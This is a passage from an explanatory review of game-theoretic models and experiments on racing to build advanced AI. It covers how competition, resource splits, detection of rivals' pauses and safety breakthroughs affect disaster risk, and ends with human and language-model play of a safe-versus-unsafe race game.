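Jensen and colleagues let players buy as much computing power as they find worthwhile. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, instead gives each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build human-level AI, and spending on safety lowers the chance of disaster if that firm wins the race.

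Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases both total speed and the risk of disaster. To illustrate this with Tullock's formula, suppose that a system's safety level equals the resources its developer spends on safety, that the whole industry has one unit to spend, and that decisiveness and enmity both equal 1. A single firm has no rival, so it spends everything on safety and reaches a level of 1. Two firms with half a unit each put a third of it into speed and reach 0.33. Five firms with a fifth of a unit each put 44 percent into speed and reach only 0.11. Going from two firms to five makes speed more attractive, but most of the drop in safety comes from the smaller budgets, since five firms with half a unit each would still reach 0.28.

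Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology forward, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, they expect to benefit from the technology's arrival, and extra resources make them safer. Beyond a critical number, they expect to lose from it, and extra resources increase the risk. A likely reason is that well-funded firms will reach the technology soon anyway. Firms that expect to benefit therefore gain little by hurrying and can put more into safety. Firms that expect to lose would prefer a delay, but their well-funded rivals will bring the technology soon whatever any one firm does, so each firm loses little by speeding up.

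Firms may keep racing even when they expect to lose from the outcome. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it, or they may believe their own systems would be safer than their rivals'.

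### A race over arrival dates

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition shortens the most dangerous stretch of AI development, the takeoff from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Another 5 percent always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Going slower is safer because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new level of capability. A disaster at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

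If there is no disaster, one lab wins the prize of commercial leadership. Each lab's chance of winning follows Hirshleifer's difference form, with arrival dates in place of efforts. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is decisiveness. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning.

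In equilibrium, the labs race at the speed at which

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

V, the value of a month, is how much the total hazard of the takeoff period falls if all the labs take one month longer. N is the number of labs. π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and the rest goes equally to all surviving labs. Here r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of waiting a month for future income, not decisiveness as in Tullock's formula.

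The condition comes from comparing what a lab gains and loses by delaying a month. With three labs and π = 0.5, arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning by 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 2.5 percent of what it expects to gain. Earlier income adds another 0.25 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. A lab that delays alone reduces only the hazard from its own system, which is a third of the industry's total. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if V is at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Labs that decided together would count the reduction in hazard from all their systems and could not gain on one another, so they would accept the delay if V were just 0.25 percent.

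| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs, decisiveness halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |

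The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research and chose κ to match. He also assumed the discount rate, the size of the prize and the growth of computing power. The model adds an estimate of how the risk would change under different incentives.

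Those estimates depend heavily on the starting risk. If racing carries a 25 percent risk, a common rule lowers it to 4 percent, so competition accounts for 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. If racing carries a risk below about 12 percent, or the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the labs choose 50 percent. The estimates also depend heavily on fixing safety research at 5 percent. Income from customers doesn't count in the labs' payoffs, so a lab that could choose would move computing power from customers to safety.

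The unrestricted common rule also nearly halts capability research. Labs spend 0.06 percent of their computing power on it and finish in 69 months only because their computing power doubles every six months in the model, about a 2,900-fold increase over the period. The version with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine as policy, and it leaves a 47 percent risk.

Racing is riskier than the common rule because labs compete for the prize and because each lab disregards the harm its speed does to the others. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If labs instead start by taking the harm to others into account, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A lab that disregards the harm to two rivals will accept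 three times as much added danger for the same gain, including a better chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent when racing carries a 25 percent risk.

### One lab's restraint, open research and the White House accord

If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the common-rule level, the other two slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would bring. The Harris School of Public Policy article is more hopeful and suggests that a firm's credible commitment to safety should lead its rivals to slow down. In Gan's model with three labs, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is worth less.

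If labs published every capability finding immediately, this would work as well as a common rule. No lab could get ahead, so each would weigh earlier income against greater danger, as they would if they decided together. Bostrom warns that openness makes the race closer and more dangerous, but he had in mind developers who share their code and can still take the lead by skimping on safety. Instant publication of everything would rule that out. Gan acknowledges that, in practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals read what they publish.

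The US president and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, 2026. According to Gan, it calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an external auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit speed.

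Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. This follows from an assumption that audits affect only safety research, but an auditor who found a serious fault might also delay a release. Even in the model, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent if audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. A common rule with the same amount of safety research would lower the risk to 4 percent.

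### Safer technology, faster racing

Extra safety research achieves less than it could because the labs respond by racing harder, in that example raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power. This is risk compensation, in which making an activity safer leads people to take more risks.

Trager, Bova and three colleagues built a model of the safety-performance tradeoff in 2022, and the research group Modeling Cooperation made an interactive version. If a breakthrough makes AI systems safer at every level of performance, a company can keep its performance the same and lower its risk, or give up some of the added safety for a more capable system. Competition pushes companies towards the more capable system, and they can end up giving up all of the added safety.

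Companies that already operate at a performance boundary, where further gains in performance are too expensive, have no practical way to trade extra safety for performance, so any improvement in safety reduces risk. Small safety breakthroughs may therefore help most when companies are reckless, since moderately careful companies have more room to respond by racing. A breakthrough can even increase total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice because it requires a particular contest success function and a breakthrough that works at every level of performance.

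Gan finds that labs partly offset better safety research by racing faster. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and the labs keep the same pace, the risk falls from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent, which brings the risk back up to 66 percent. Over a range of improvements, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. With the largest improvement, a doubling of productivity, the labs reach the model's 95 percent limit on capability research, so faster racing cancels 29 percent of the gain, compared with 34 percent when productivity rises by half.

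### Firms that can see each other stop

In the models above, each firm chooses its pace once, but real firms can watch their rivals and change course. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this remark and examines when two firms with such preferences would stop.

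In their model, each firm advances until it decides to stop for good. The danger depends on the leader's technology and ends once both firms have stopped. Suppose the technology has become so dangerous that either firm would stop if its rival stood still. If one firm stops and the other sees it immediately, the other will stop too. Each firm can predict this, so neither goes past that point in any equilibrium.

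Competition still makes the firms go further than they otherwise would. In one example, where the market is divided by the difference form, they may continue until the disaster rate reaches 0.8 per unit of time, whereas they would stop at 0.3 if market shares did not depend on technology.

Slow detection makes things worse, because a firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But detection may have to be very slow for this to happen. In another example, disaster would strike after one unit of time on average, yet racing forever is an equilibrium only if a stop takes more than 15 units on average to detect. Stopping is attractive even with a small chance of success, because survivors keep their profits indefinitely.

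Stopping also depends on trust between the firms. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops. In the same example, with an average detection time of two units, stopping together is an equilibrium only if each firm gives its rival at least a 9 percent chance of being rational. Above about 17 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium for rational firms. When trust is low, faster detection can destroy an agreement to stop together, because it encourages each firm to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

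In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and resume, and safety research advances steadily in the background. When the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low, the firms race. When it is high, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both are possible equilibria. A less dangerous technology therefore makes racing more likely, much as in risk compensation. Faster progress in safety research makes racing less likely, because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth.

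In "Racing to the Precipice", knowing a rival's capability can lead a team to cut safety, because teams can use that information only to choose their own safety level. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same information reduces danger, because firms need it to detect and respond to a rival that has resumed racing. If firms hide new models until release, then at intermediate levels of danger they can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short.

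### When a state might prefer a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues argue that self-interest can favour a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Their model is again a single-move game, this time between two states. Each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its technology fully safe. A state that pauses may still win later.

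A simplified version shows when a moratorium can hold. Two equally capable states each choose to race or pause, and a racing state always beats a pausing one. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a disaster, which has a 15 percent chance of happening if either state races, costs C. If both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that races alone expects 0.85 − 0.15C, so it prefers to pause if the other does and C is above about 2.3. If losing is worth 0.3 instead, the threshold falls to about 1.3. But if the other state races, pausing gives it the win without reducing the risk of disaster, so racing is better however large C is. Self-interest could therefore keep both states in a moratorium if C is high enough, but neither would start one alone.

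In the full model, uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing rational in more cases. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker one races, since racing is the weaker state's only real chance of winning. If C is high enough, each state pauses whatever the other does.

The argument therefore depends on how harmful governments think a disaster would be. Roussel and colleagues believe this perceived harm is rising and cite open letters and opinion polls, including a 2023 poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. The letters and polls are evidence of public concern, but only weak evidence of how a government would weigh disaster against defeat by a rival.

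### People and language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race by pairing participants recruited online as rival companies. The experiment was completed by 340 people. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Unsafe moved a player forward by 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned 1.4 more points, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

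The player who had gone furthest won 100 points but could then lose everything. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of this, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

In this experiment the player in front wins for certain, as in "Racing to the Precipice", so it is not a Tullock contest. A setback harms only the player who suffers it. The experiment therefore can't show how people respond to decisiveness or to a disaster they share with their rivals.

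Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and the results supported neither. People chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their general risk tolerance did not predict their choices. Later analysis found that the odds of a person choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if a rival had chosen it in the previous round. This fits models in which firms respond to each other, but the analysis was exploratory and does not prove cause and effect.

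The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

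Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and compared 420 of their action sequences with 340 human ones. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Most of the models were also far more uniform than people. When the researchers sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns, the human sequences covered all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

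Changing the prompt from the most cautious personality to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested for this. It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model outside the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The models' choices are therefore poor evidence of how an AI system would behave if it made decisions for a real developer.

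Small trials with three, four and five players showed no consistent effect of group size. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Adding players also changed the payoffs in each round, so the trials could not isolate the effect of extra competitors.
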